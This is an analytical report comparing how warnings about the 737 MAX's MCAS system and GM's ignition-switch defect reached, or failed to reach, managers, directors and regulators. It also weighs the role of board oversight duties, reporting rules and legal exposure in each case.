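The survey does show that a substantial share of respondents were afraid to report pressure through the channel meant to protect them. This fear is especially damaging because a company that receives few complaints may conclude that there is little pressure. Teal and Leverkuhn both told the committee that they knew of the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem. The FAA took it more seriously. In November 2018, it opened a formal compliance action against Boeing over pressure on representatives, and it later rejected Boeing's response.

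Representatives could not be sure that the FAA would act on what they reported, either. FAA managers overruled their own specialists over the 737 MAX's rudder cables, for example. The committee described formal objections by specialists as relatively infrequent. But in an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 49 percent of respondents did not believe that the agency would address safety concerns, although 71 percent believed that their immediate managers supported safety. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff responded, and they may have been unhappier than the rest.

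### What the program's leaders knew

Teal and Leverkuhn could have ordered changes to MCAS. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign in March 2016, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. All three facts bore directly on whether a more powerful MCAS was safe.

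Teal, the chief project engineer, said he had relied on the program's engineers, but he did not supervise any of them. "[N]one of them worked for me but all of them worked for me", he said. The committee thought this structure weakened accountability. Teal had the authority to approve the work of people who reported to other managers, and they could assume that he already knew what he needed to know.

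Both men gave their interviews in May 2020, when the crashes had led to lawsuits and several investigations, so they had reason to say they had not known. The dates support part of Teal's account. The emails about repeated activation came in June 2016, more than two months after he approved the redesign. But the question about the single sensor had been raised three months before his approval, and on the day he gave it, engineers issued a new version of the MCAS requirements that included the ten-second finding. If Teal did not know about the sensor question or the ten-second finding, it was because nobody had told him and he had not asked.

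Both men did receive news of a commercial threat. The February 2015 email warning that simulator training would be "unrecoverable" was addressed to them, among others, and its subject line asked for help. The author knew that the training level was a goal of the whole program, so it was obvious who needed to know it was in danger. The engineers who recorded the ten-second test may have seen their finding as one technical entry among many. The email shows that employees knew how to reach the program's leaders when they considered something urgent, though a single email cannot prove that bad commercial news always reached leaders faster at Boeing.

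Boeing also rewarded Teal for keeping the program on time, giving him restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016. There is no sign that this made him ignore a warning about MCAS, since he said he had received none, but it gave him little reason to look for one.

### Was it concealment?

*Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) includes "deception by the company" in its summary of the committee's findings. Boeing said it had no duty to hand over the test data. It continued to defend removing MCAS from the operations manual even after the Lion Air crash, telling the FAA in January 2019 that its reasons were still "valid" and that MCAS did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety".

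The 2013 minutes are the best evidence for the charge of concealment. Boeing employees discussed how a full description of MCAS might affect the FAA's decisions, and they chose a description that would attract less attention. They could have done this just to avoid questions from the FAA, without believing that MCAS was dangerous. Those questions might have revealed the danger to Boeing as well.

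The evidence of deliberate concealment is weaker for the ten-second test. Boeing did not give the FAA the result, which any regulator would have wanted, but the committee did not produce a document in which someone decided to withhold it. The engineers may have failed to send it because nobody asked for it and no rule required them to. The FAA was left uninformed in both cases, but a company would need different remedies for the two problems. Punishing deception might deter another plan like the one in 2013, but it would do little about a test result that employees never thought to send. A clear duty to report such results would at least make someone responsible for sending them.

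## What did Boeing's managers and directors learn once the aircraft was flying?

In August 2017, three months after the 737 MAX carried its first passengers, Boeing engineers found that a cockpit warning did not work on most of the aircraft. This warning, called the angle-of-attack "disagree" alert, is meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft and did not tell the airlines or the FAA about the fault until after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. By then, senior people at Boeing and the FAA knew of a much more serious problem, which was that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

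### The alert that did not work

The alert was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing meant it to be standard equipment, but the supplier's software enabled the alert only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack gauge, an option that about a fifth of airlines had bought.

The engineers reviewed the fault, concluded that it did not affect safety, and postponed the repair to the next planned update of the display software, which Boeing expected in 2020. In a statement of May 2019, Boeing said that the engineers had followed its standard process, and that senior leaders took no part in the review and learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had an interest in saying so, but the statement also reflects badly on the company, because it means that engineers could leave a warning not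 working on most of the fleet for three years without asking anyone senior.

Airlines got their first hint of the problem on November 6, 2018, eight days after the crash, when a Boeing bulletin mentioned that the alert was available only on aircraft with the optional gauge. This wording made a software fault sound like a result of what the customer had ordered. Around the same time, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers had found the problem in 2017. In December, a Boeing safety review board reconsidered the question and reached the same conclusion as the engineers.

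The alert mattered more for maintenance than for flying the aircraft. Boeing had a reasonable argument that pilots did not need it to fly, and it would have given them no information about MCAS. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the sensor fitted in Denpasar was off by 21 degrees, about twice the difference needed to set off the alert. If the alert had worked on the flight to Jakarta, the captain could have reported it, and mechanics would have had a reason to check the sensor before the next crew took off. The investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the crash.

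The FAA also disagreed with Boeing about the rules. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the regulations did not require such an alert, but that once Boeing had made it part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. The engineers had asked only whether the fault was dangerous, not whether Boeing could lawfully deliver the aircraft. The answer to that second question would have brought in the FAA.

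### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the 737, warned of a different danger through a different route. He oversaw production support for final assembly, according to his lawyer, Havian (2019), in *Whistleblower Information Regarding Boeing 737 Production Concerns and 737 MAX Crashes*.

In 2018 Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Aratani and Duncan reported for The Washington Post that Pierson described the result as a "factory in chaos". Employees were working seven days a week and overtime had more than doubled. The factory was short of mechanics, electricians and technicians, and Pierson said some people were doing jobs they had no training for.

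Pierson went first to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. FlightGlobal reported that in June 2018 he recommended that Boeing halt production for a time so the factory could "regroup". He wrote to Campbell that the situation made him hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. They met in July. By Pierson's account, he told Campbell he had seen the military suspend operations over lesser safety problems, and Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing did not halt production, and Pierson retired in August.

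After the Lion Air crash, he tried again from outside the company. In December 2018 he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and then discussed his concerns with Michael Luttig, the general counsel. He was dissatisfied with the response and wrote to the board of directors in February 2019 (Pierson, 2019, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*). The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed less than three weeks later. He or his lawyer then contacted the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, the head of the FAA and the secretary of transportation.

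Compared with the GM cases, Pierson was remarkably successful at escalating his concerns. He reached a manager who could have stopped production, and then the chief executive, the directors and the top lawyer, Luttig, who dealt with him in person. GM's general counsel, by contrast, said he had never heard of the ignition switch lawsuits.

Boeing said that it had taken Pierson's concerns seriously, and that they received fresh scrutiny at the highest levels when he raised them again after retiring. It also pointed out that he had not identified a particular defect. That was fair, since he had warned about conditions likely to cause defects, which a manager cannot repair as directly as a faulty switch. But he had proposed a specific step, a pause, which would have given Boeing a way to find out whether tired and untrained workers were making mistakes that mattered.

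His concerns about production were different from the MCAS defect, though both involved the 737 MAX and came up after the crashes. MCAS was a design flaw, so a perfectly assembled aircraft would still have pushed its nose down on a false reading, and pausing production at Renton would not have changed the software. Pierson's best argument for a connection was about the sensors. In *Whistleblower Testifies On Unsafe Conditions At Boeing 737 Factory*, O'Connor reports that Pierson told the House committee nobody had asked why two new sensors had failed on two new aircraft that Boeing had tested at Renton in the summer of 2018.

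The question was a good one, but it doesn't fit the Lion Air crash well. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the last flight was the refurbished one installed in Denpasar, not the one Boeing had fitted at Renton. Trouble with the original sensor may have started the chain of events without directly causing the crash. Boeing called any link between the factory and the crashes "completely unfounded", according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*. Nobody has shown that poor work at Renton caused either crash. Pierson could still have been right that the factory was unsafe and needed attention, even if its work caused neither crash.

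### The months between the crashes

Boeing's bulletin of November 6 also warned of the most important danger, that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the aircraft push its nose down, and that the movement could start again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing told crews to follow an existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves on its own, which includes throwing the two cut-off switches. The FAA issued an order the next day making these instructions mandatory. Neither document named MCAS. Boeing first named it to airlines in a message on November 10, which is how many pilots learned that the system existed.

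On November 27, Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice president, met representatives of American Airlines pilots. CBS News later obtained a recording of the meeting. The pilots complained that the Lion Air crew had not known the system was on their aircraft. Sinnett doubted that knowing about it would have changed the outcome, and said a pilot might see such a failure once in a million miles. He said a software fix was coming but Boeing did not want to rush it. That day, Boeing said publicly that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

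A week later, on December 3, 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a change to MCAS there would be about 15 more fatal crashes among some 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years. To help officials decide how quickly to act on a defect, the FAA estimates how many people it will kill over the life of a fleet if nobody fixes it. The crash estimate became public a year later, at the House hearing where Pierson testified.

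The estimate of fifteen crashes covered the fleet's whole life, which helps explain why officials did not see it as an overwhelming case for grounding the aircraft. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying when the FAA grounded them in March 2019. By simple proportion, the estimate implied roughly a 3 percent chance of a crash in a year with a fleet of that size, and Boeing expected to have the repair ready well within a year. An official who trusted the estimate could conclude that the directive to pilots would be enough for a few months.

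The FAA assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would handle the failure correctly. Of the two crews that had faced it by then, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help. Two cases are far too few to establish a failure rate, but they should have raised doubts about the assumed rate of 1 in 100. The implied rate of crashes also seemed too low, because the aircraft had been in service for only 17 months when the first one crashed.

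In the second crash, the Ethiopian Airlines crew threw the cut-off switches, as the procedure required. This cut power to the stabilizer motor, so they had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, which they could not do at the speed the aircraft had reached. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure headed its account of the estimate "Gambling with the Public's Safety". That heading is harsh on the FAA staff who produced the estimate, since they had identified an unacceptable long-term risk and said that the aircraft needed a repair. The gamble was the decision to keep flying until the repair arrived. Another heading in the committee's report, "Who Knew?", reflects remaining doubt about how far up the agency the estimate had gone. Leaders at the FAA and Boeing did know about the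 danger itself, since the FAA had issued an emergency directive about it and Muilenburg knew that Boeing was rewriting the software.

This was therefore a failure to respond, unlike the earlier failures at Boeing and most of those at GM. Better channels for warnings would not have helped much, because the people who could ground the aircraft already had the essential facts. They trusted a written instruction to pilots more than the evidence justified. Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing would have decided differently if it had known then what it had since learned, but Boeing already knew the result of the ten-second simulator test when it made the decision.

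### What directors must monitor

Directors leave daily operations to managers, but they have a legal duty to make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's most important risks. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996), and it applies to Boeing and GM because both are incorporated in Delaware.

Glasscock, the judge in the GM shareholders' case, explained that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting to them, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough, because Delaware allows companies to excuse directors from paying damages for it, and GM had done so.

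Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. These suits are "derivative", which means that shareholders sue on behalf of the company and the company receives any money. The board normally decides whether to sue. To bypass it, shareholders must give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of directors could judge the matter impartially, usually by showing that the directors face a substantial risk of personal liability. Glasscock saw "a whiff of irony" in asking a court to decide whether it would be futile to ask directors to sue themselves. Most such suits fail at this stage, before anyone testifies.

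In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court showed that the obstacle could be overcome. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court did not think this was enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

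### The Boeing directors in court

Boeing shareholders, led by two public pension funds, made the same argument in a suit against the company's directors. On September 7, 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claims to proceed. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, described her decision as one of a series of Delaware rulings in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a "corporate trauma" over product safety.

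Zurn had to accept the shareholders' factual allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in their favor. The allegations were based partly on a large set of board documents, which the funds had obtained by using their right to inspect company records. If those documents contained no discussion of a subject, Zurn could reasonably infer that the directors had not discussed it.

According to the shareholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board set aside no regular time for safety, and managers had no duty to send it regular safety reports. Managers told the directors about safety when they chose to, usually when the news was good. Before the first crash, no established channel brought employees' complaints to the board. Zurn treated aircraft safety at Boeing as the Delaware Supreme Court had treated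 food safety at Blue Bell, and found it plausible that the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor safety.

The directors' conduct after the Lion Air crash gave the shareholders a second claim. The board held its first call about the crash more than three weeks later, on November 23, 2018, and attendance was optional. Muilenburg had already told the directors that press reports about withheld information were wrong. The crash appears in the records mostly as a problem of publicity, litigation and production. In February 2019, the month of Pierson's letter, the board decided to delay its own investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

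Zurn called the crash a "red flag" that the board had ignored. The directors could have argued that they lacked the expertise to second-guess engineers and the FAA, and that waiting for an official inquiry is normal. This argument is somewhat persuasive about what caused the crash, but less so about whether the aircraft should keep flying in the meantime, which the directors could have asked Muilenburg without knowing any engineering.

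After the second crash, David Calhoun, then the lead director, told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first one and had considered grounding the aircraft. The board's records did not support him. Zurn thought his statements suggested that the directors knew what they should have done, which helped the case against them on its hardest point, proving bad faith.

Zurn dismissed the shareholders' claims against Boeing's officers and a claim about the terms on which Muilenburg left. In November 2021, before any trial, the parties agreed to settle the remaining claims for $237.5 million without an admission of wrongdoing. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, so the settlement cost the directors nothing personally and did not compensate the families of the dead.

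### Why GM's directors escaped

GM's directors had heard even less than Boeing's. The shareholders who sued them complained that the board knew nothing about the switch until February 2014. According to Glasscock, several more warnings stopped in the legal department. In April 2012 another outside law firm, Eckert Seamans, linked the switch to the airbag failures and warned of punitive damages. In 2013 King & Spalding concluded that a jury would almost "certainly" find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled that case, too, without the general counsel hearing about it.

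Glasscock nevertheless dismissed the suit in June 2015. The shareholders' own documents showed that the board received reports. Its risk committee, and later its audit committee, reviewed a list of the company's 25 top risks. One of these was "quality", which GM defined as major or chronic product problems leading to a large recall. The directors also looked at warranty costs, satisfaction surveys and letters from unhappy customers. In Glasscock's view, the shareholders were asking for a better system, but the law required only that the directors try in good faith to have a system.

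GM's system for overseeing risk had obvious weaknesses. In April 2011 GM's auditors told the audit committee that management lacked the knowledge or skills to assess risks. That November the board gave the chief risk officer's job to the general auditor, who then had to review his own work, and in August 2012 it abolished the risk committee. Materials for a March 2012 meeting listed incidents causing "customer death/injury" among the events that could expose GM to risk. The shareholders found it shocking that no director had asked why customers were dying. Glasscock saw no sign in any of this that the directors knew their system was failing. He also would not infer that they knew from the "GM nod", which Barra had described as a habit of managers.

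| | GM | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for product safety | None with overall responsibility | None |
| Regular reports | Top risks, including "quality" | None on safety, as alleged |
| Directors first knew of a serious danger | February 2014, the month of the first recall | After the Lion Air crash, over four months before the second |
| Ruling | Dismissed, 2015 | Main claims allowed, 2021 |

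The clearest difference between the two cases is how much time passed between the directors learning of the problem and the company acting on it. GM was already recalling cars when its directors learned about the switch, so they had no chance to ignore it. Boeing's directors had more than four months to ask whether the aircraft was safe, which is why only Boeing's board faced a plausible claim of ignoring a red flag.

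It doesn't explain the other claim, about the lack of any system. The two boards look more alike on that point than one would expect from the outcomes. Valukas found that no single GM committee was responsible for vehicle safety and that the board rarely discussed individual safety issues. Zurn counted very similar facts against Boeing. Glasscock rejected the claim against GM's directors despite these facts, partly because he reasoned that a report on the quality of cars necessarily involves their safety. The engineers' "customer convenience" label is evidence against this, since directors reading a quality report based on that label would have learned nothing about danger.

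The law had also changed. The Delaware Supreme Court approved Glasscock's reasoning in February 2016, three years before *Marchand*. The Race to the Bottom's *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts*, a commentary on the GM case, objected that the ruling left directors with no duty to build a "better" reporting system. After *Marchand*, GM's shareholders could have argued that lists of top risks and customer letters were no substitute for monitoring vehicle safety. They might still have lost, because GM's board, unlike Boeing's, could point to regular meetings at which someone reported on product problems.

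## Did legal exposure speed or block escalation in the two cases?

Legal exposure both sped and blocked escalation at GM, at different times, but it was not the main reason warnings stalled at either company. Injury claims gave GM's engineers evidence they had failed to assemble themselves. One of the resulting lawsuits then delayed their investigation by about four months, and the duty to notify NHTSA gave GM's staff a reason to postpone a decision. At Boeing, the evidence from before the first crash is mostly about certification and pilot training, with very little about lawsuits or prosecution.

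### Injury claims at GM

The best evidence that legal claims pushed a warning upward comes from the summer of 2011. An in-house lawyer who handled airbag claims had noticed that several Cobalt crashes involved an unexplained "anomaly" in the ignition switch, and thought Product Investigations was paying it too little attention. GM admitted, in the statement of facts it agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, that its lawyers took the "unusual step" of arranging a meeting with that group. They met on July 27, the day after King & Spalding evaluated the Sullivan crash. An engineer who tracked airbag failures showed photographs of three of the worst crashes and pointed out that the ignition had often been in "accessory" or "off". The group's senior manager, who had called the problem "ugly" before the meeting, then assigned an investigator.

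The investigator made little progress in six months, so the airbag lawyer called another meeting in March 2012. Two weeks later, engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt, and they sent a colleague to buy fish-weighing scales to measure the force. By the next day, the senior manager and the lawyer who advised on recalls had heard that the weak switch was probably to blame. In May, the recall lawyer asked a GM vice president to take charge of the matter.

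GM's lawyers, whom Valukas criticized for a lack of urgency, had thus started and later revived the investigation that found the cause, and had taken it to a vice president. There is strong evidence that claims sped up escalation, because GM's engineers had done nothing comparable since they began tracking the airbag failures in 2007. It is less clear that the lawyers acted out of fear of paying damages, because handling claims also gave them crash data and engineers' opinions on many similar accidents. King & Spalding had warned of punitive damages in one case almost nine months before the July meeting, and GM had responded by settling it.

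People suing GM supplied information too. In 2012 the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a Virginia crash found GM's 2005 service bulletin and blamed the switch for the airbag failure. Their expert cited the Indiana University study of 2007. The people investigating the defect at GM did not receive that study until late July 2012, when GM's airbag lawyer forwarded it to Product Investigations. The Melton family's discovery in April 2013 that GM had changed the switch was even more useful, because it explained why the newer cars did not have the problem.

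But the Melton lawsuit then slowed the investigation. The day after he testified, DeGiorgio took apart two switches and saw the difference between them. He later said he told his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to let the legal department handle it. Around May 2, the lawyer who advised on recalls hired an outside expert, as part of the Melton case, to find out why only some model years had the fault. GM's investigator understood that he had to put his own work on hold. He and his manager did not join the meetings with the expert until GM had settled the lawsuit. By July the expert had confirmed the difference DeGiorgio found in April.

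During this pause, on June 22, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt ran into trees and the driver's airbag failed. The ignition was in the "accessory" position. GM could not have repaired many cars by then even if it had ordered a recall in May, so it would be wrong to say the pause caused his death.

The lawsuit almost certainly caused the pause in the recall inquiry, but GM's lawyers may not have intended to delay a recall. Product Investigations had itself asked for an outside expert, and having one person answer the question for both the lawsuit and the inquiry could have seemed efficient. Hiring an expert for a lawsuit can also help keep the findings confidential, though GM did not admit to that motive.

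GM's lawyers treated warnings about punitive damages as a reason to settle rather than to recall cars. In July 2013 King & Spalding told GM that the Melton family's lawyer could argue that the company had known about the defect since the first Cobalts and "essentially has done nothing" for nine years. The firm advised GM to settle. GM did so for $5 million and took another five months to announce a recall. The settlement removed the danger of a verdict in that case but did not fix the cars. The warning would have been a reason for a recall if someone had estimated the future claims from all the cars still on the road, but there is no sign in GM's admissions that anyone did.

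Boeing can't be compared with GM on legal exposure before October 2018, because nobody had yet died or been injured in a 737 MAX crash. In its records, the board treated the Lion Air crash partly as a litigation problem. This is some evidence of the directors' priorities, but it doesn't show whether the threat of lawsuits kept engineers quiet.

### A deadline that starts with a decision

According to NHTSA's consent order, a carmaker has five working days to report a defect after it learns of the defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety. At GM, only the three vice presidents could make that decision. No other employee, not even the safety director, had authority to report a defect to NHTSA without their vote.

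A rule of this kind can give a company a reason not to decide. Investigating a suspicion brings the company closer to a decision, and the decision leads to a public recall within about a week, whether or not it has parts and answers ready. If the company leaves the question open, it can tell itself that it has nothing to report yet.

GM's staff came close to saying this themselves. In December 2013 the director who ran the recall process told a vice president that the "absolute last thing" GM should do was rush a decision and have it appear on NHTSA's website before the company could fix the cars. "[W]e aren't ready for a decision", she wrote. Her staff had already moved the item from a November 18 meeting to December 3, and then to December 17. GM admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that by this time everyone involved knew a recall was inevitable and they were only deciding when to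 make it official.

GM notified NHTSA on February 7, 2014, five working days after its vice presidents voted for the recall on January 31, so it was on time if the deadline ran from the vote. But GM admitted to NHTSA that the notice was late, and admitted to prosecutors that it was about 20 months late, because its staff had known about the danger since the spring of 2012. The words "in good faith" presumably stop a company from avoiding the duty by refusing to decide, but a regulator can enforce them only after it learns what the company knew, which in this case took an investigation. NHTSA evidently considered postponement a real risk, since it made GM promise not to delay recall meetings just because GM had not yet found a defect's precise cause or a remedy.

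The inference that the reporting duty delayed the decision is strong for those last three months but weaker for 2012 and early 2013. GM staff then wanted to give NHTSA and the public a "complete root cause", but they also wanted an affordable repair and enough parts, which a careful company would want whatever the law required.

GM also confirmed what employees had told Valukas about the 2005 service bulletin. The senior manager of Product Investigations had the word "stall" left out to avoid NHTSA's attention, even though he knew customers would use it. He may still have thought the fault harmless, since NHTSA had agreed with GM that stalls were not always safety defects. Over the next nine years, only about 430 customers received the key insert the bulletin recommended. The omission is clear evidence that fear of a regulator reduced what outsiders learned, but the manager himself had the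 information and could have pressed for a recall.

NHTSA's questions could also move a warning forward. In the spring of 2007, the agency asked GM about the high number of complaints about airbags in Cobalts and Ions. GM then told an engineer to track the failures, and in May Product Investigations raised the subject at the weekly meeting where the recall process starts, but did not follow up. In July 2013, NHTSA's head of defect investigations complained more generally that GM was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act". GM responded with meetings and slides meant to reassure the agency. The specific question in 2007 prompted more action from GM than the general complaint in 2013, but NHTSA could not ask specifically about a switch defect that GM had not reported.

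### How much a late notice cost

The maximum fine of $35 million comes to about $16 for each of the 2,190,934 cars GM recalled. Without that cap, a fine at the rate of $7,000 a car could have reached about $15.3 billion, more than 400 times as much.

The cap also meant that a longer delay did not increase the fine. Because 5,000 cars were enough to reach the maximum, GM was liable for the full $35 million as soon as it missed the deadline. A manager who realized in the summer of 2012 that GM was already late could not reduce the fine by hurrying, and reporting the defect would have revealed the lateness. In December 2013, the safety director and the lawyer who advised on recalls worried about how GM's "timeline" would look to NHTSA. GM's admissions do not show whether this worry made them want to move faster or slower.

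The capped fine could still have been large enough to matter. GM estimated that new switches for the Cobalt and G5 would cost $37.7 million, and waiting only postponed that expense. At an illustrative interest rate of 5 percent, a 20-month delay would have saved about $3.1 million, and the fine was eleven times larger. On these figures, delay made financial sense only if GM thought its chance of paying the fine was less than about one in eleven, or if it hoped to avoid the recall altogether. There is no evidence that anyone at GM did this calculation, so we can't assume that the weakness of the penalty influenced them.

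### Boeing's reason to describe MCAS as old

Boeing faced a similar incentive before certification. A feature that looked new could bring closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training, and a simulator requirement would have triggered a discount Boeing had promised Southwest. Employees therefore had a strong reason for their 2013 decision to describe MCAS as part of an existing system.

The car reporting rule and the aircraft certification rules both depended heavily on how the company classified its own product. GM could delay a recall by not calling the switch a safety defect, and Boeing could avoid some scrutiny by not calling MCAS a new function. Boeing wanted to avoid the cost of complying with the rules. This was not strictly legal exposure, because nobody would have sued, fined or prosecuted Boeing for adding a new function. GM, by contrast, had already broken a rule when it delayed its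 recall.

There is strong evidence that the rules encouraged Boeing to understate MCAS, because the participants wrote down their reason. There is weaker evidence that this stopped a particular warning. When employees questioned repeated activation in 2016, their colleagues gave them technical answers and did not mention training. The harm occurred at the FAA, where the understated description gave specialists less reason to ask the questions that Boeing's own staff were dismissing. Without certification rules, Boeing would have had no reason to play down MCAS to the FAA, but also no outside reviewers to catch its mistakes.

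### GM's criminal settlement

In its deferred prosecution agreement of September 2015, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 to February 2014. It paid $900 million, which was almost 26 times the NHTSA fine and about $411 for each recalled car. Prosecutors deferred prosecution for three years and imposed an independent monitor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company*, one of the monitor's tasks was to review how well GM passed allegations and engineering analyses from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls.

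Congress had not made it a crime for a carmaker to report a defect late, so prosecutors had to rely on the laws against concealing facts from a regulator and against wire fraud. U.S. Attorney Preet Bharara told reporters that his office had to apply the laws as it found them, according to Courthouse News. The fraud charge was partly about the roughly 800 used cars with the defective switch that GM's dealers sold in 2012 and 2013 with a GM certificate stating that the ignition and keys had passed a safety check.

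These laws made it easier to prosecute a company for misleading statements than for silence alone. Someone at GM worried about prosecution would therefore have been careful about what the company told NHTSA. Yet in October 2012, five months after engineers confirmed the weak torque, the safety director and others went to Washington to describe how promptly GM dealt with defects. This suggests they were not thinking much about criminal law. They may also have believed what they said, since GM did handle some other defects quickly.

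### The criminal case against Boeing

The government's case against Boeing lasted much longer and ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and received a deferred prosecution agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* and *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, describe the later steps.

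| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors file the charge and the deferred prosecution agreement together |
| May 14, 2024 | The Justice Department finds that Boeing has breached the agreement |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 5, 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea agreement |
| May 29, 2025 | The department agrees not to prosecute Boeing |
| November 6, 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge |
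| March 31, 2026 | The Fifth Circuit rejects the families' petitions |
| May 2026 | The Fifth Circuit refuses to rehear the case |

Boeing committed the breach by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. In the 2025 deal, it promised another $1.1 billion for fines, compensation and improvements to safety and quality. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit the company. O'Connor said precedent did not let him block the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest, WTOP reported.

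Some of the crash victims' families objected, but the Fifth Circuit ruled that the government had consulted them adequately about the 2025 deal. It said it had no jurisdiction to review whether dismissing the charge was right. It also dismissed their complaint about the 2021 agreement as moot, because Boeing's breach had already released the government from it.

Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, attacked this reasoning in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. The same court had rejected an earlier petition as premature (Higginson, 2023), and now the judges told the families that it was too late. Cassell was arguing for his clients, but he had a point, because O'Connor had found that the government violated the families' right to be consulted before the 2021 agreement, and no court ever gave them a remedy. In April, the families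 asked the full court to close what they called a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*), but the court refused (Curley, 2026). Boeing's lawyer said, however, that more than 60 other families supported the 2025 deal.

All of this happened after the crashes, so it cannot have affected the warnings about MCAS. It is a little evidence about whether the threat of prosecution changes a company. Boeing spent more than three years under that threat, with a specific duty to improve its fraud prevention, and the Justice Department still found its program inadequate. But the department did not find that Boeing had suppressed a particular safety warning in those years, so the breach is little evidence about escalation.

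No individual at GM faced charges, as JURIST reported, and at Boeing a jury in 2022 acquitted Mark Forkner, the only employee prosecutors charged.

### Did anyone fear prosecution before the harm?

The GM employees described in the U.S. Department of Justice's statement of facts worried about cost, spare parts, customers and NHTSA, but none appears to have weighed the risk of personal prosecution. The concerns stated in Boeing's 2013 minutes were certification, training and cost.

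Employees may have been afraid even though the record doesn't mention it. People seldom write down that they fear prison, and some GM employees avoided taking notes at safety meetings. GM and prosecutors also agreed on the text of the statement of facts to settle a case against the company, so neither had much reason to include an employee's private fears.

But fear of personal prosecution probably had little influence in either case, although this conclusion is tentative. The duty to report a defect belonged to GM, not to its employees, and breaking it was not in itself a crime. Most of the people who misjudged the switch or MCAS did not believe they were dealing with a serious danger, so they had little reason to expect prosecution. The safety director's trip to Washington in October 2012 also suggests that the fear was weak.

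### If the law had been the main cause

Legal fear was probably not the main cause of the failures, which seem mostly to have begun before lawsuits or penalties were in sight. At GM, DeGiorgio approved the switch in 2002 because of the production schedule, and engineers rejected repairs in March 2005 because of cost and time. GM's lawyers did not begin seeing the relevant claims until 2006. At Boeing, employees dismissed questions about MCAS more than two years before the first crash.

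If legal exposure blocked escalation, GM should also have been slow to deal with other defects that carried the same legal risks. GM told NHTSA in November 2013 that it had taken an average of 84 days in 2012 to go from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall, down from 160 in 2008. The switch had been under formal investigation for about 804 days before it reached the first recall meeting that month. However, GM chose the averages to impress the agency, and they leave out defects still awaiting a recall. A direct comparison is GM's March 2010 recall of Cobalts over an unrelated power steering fault, when it acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. The switch could also cut off power steering and was subject to the same law, but GM did not recall cars over it at the time.

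The power steering recall weakens the explanation that GM simply didn't know better. Ignorance explains much of what happened before 2012, especially the failure to connect the key with the airbags, although GM admitted that some employees understood by 2001 that the airbags' control unit would lose power if the ignition left "run". In May 2009 a supplier told a group that included an in-house lawyer and a member of Product Investigations that an ignition recorded as "off" was one of two possible explanations for the airbags' failure to deploy in a fatal crash. By the spring of 2012 the people who needed to know did, so ignorance cannot explain the last 20 months of delay.

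Cost and schedule best explain GM's decisions in 2002 and 2005 and much of what Boeing did before certification. They explain less of what GM did after 2012. The staff wanted an affordable repair, but the expense was small for a company of GM's size, and they knew GM would eventually have to pay it.

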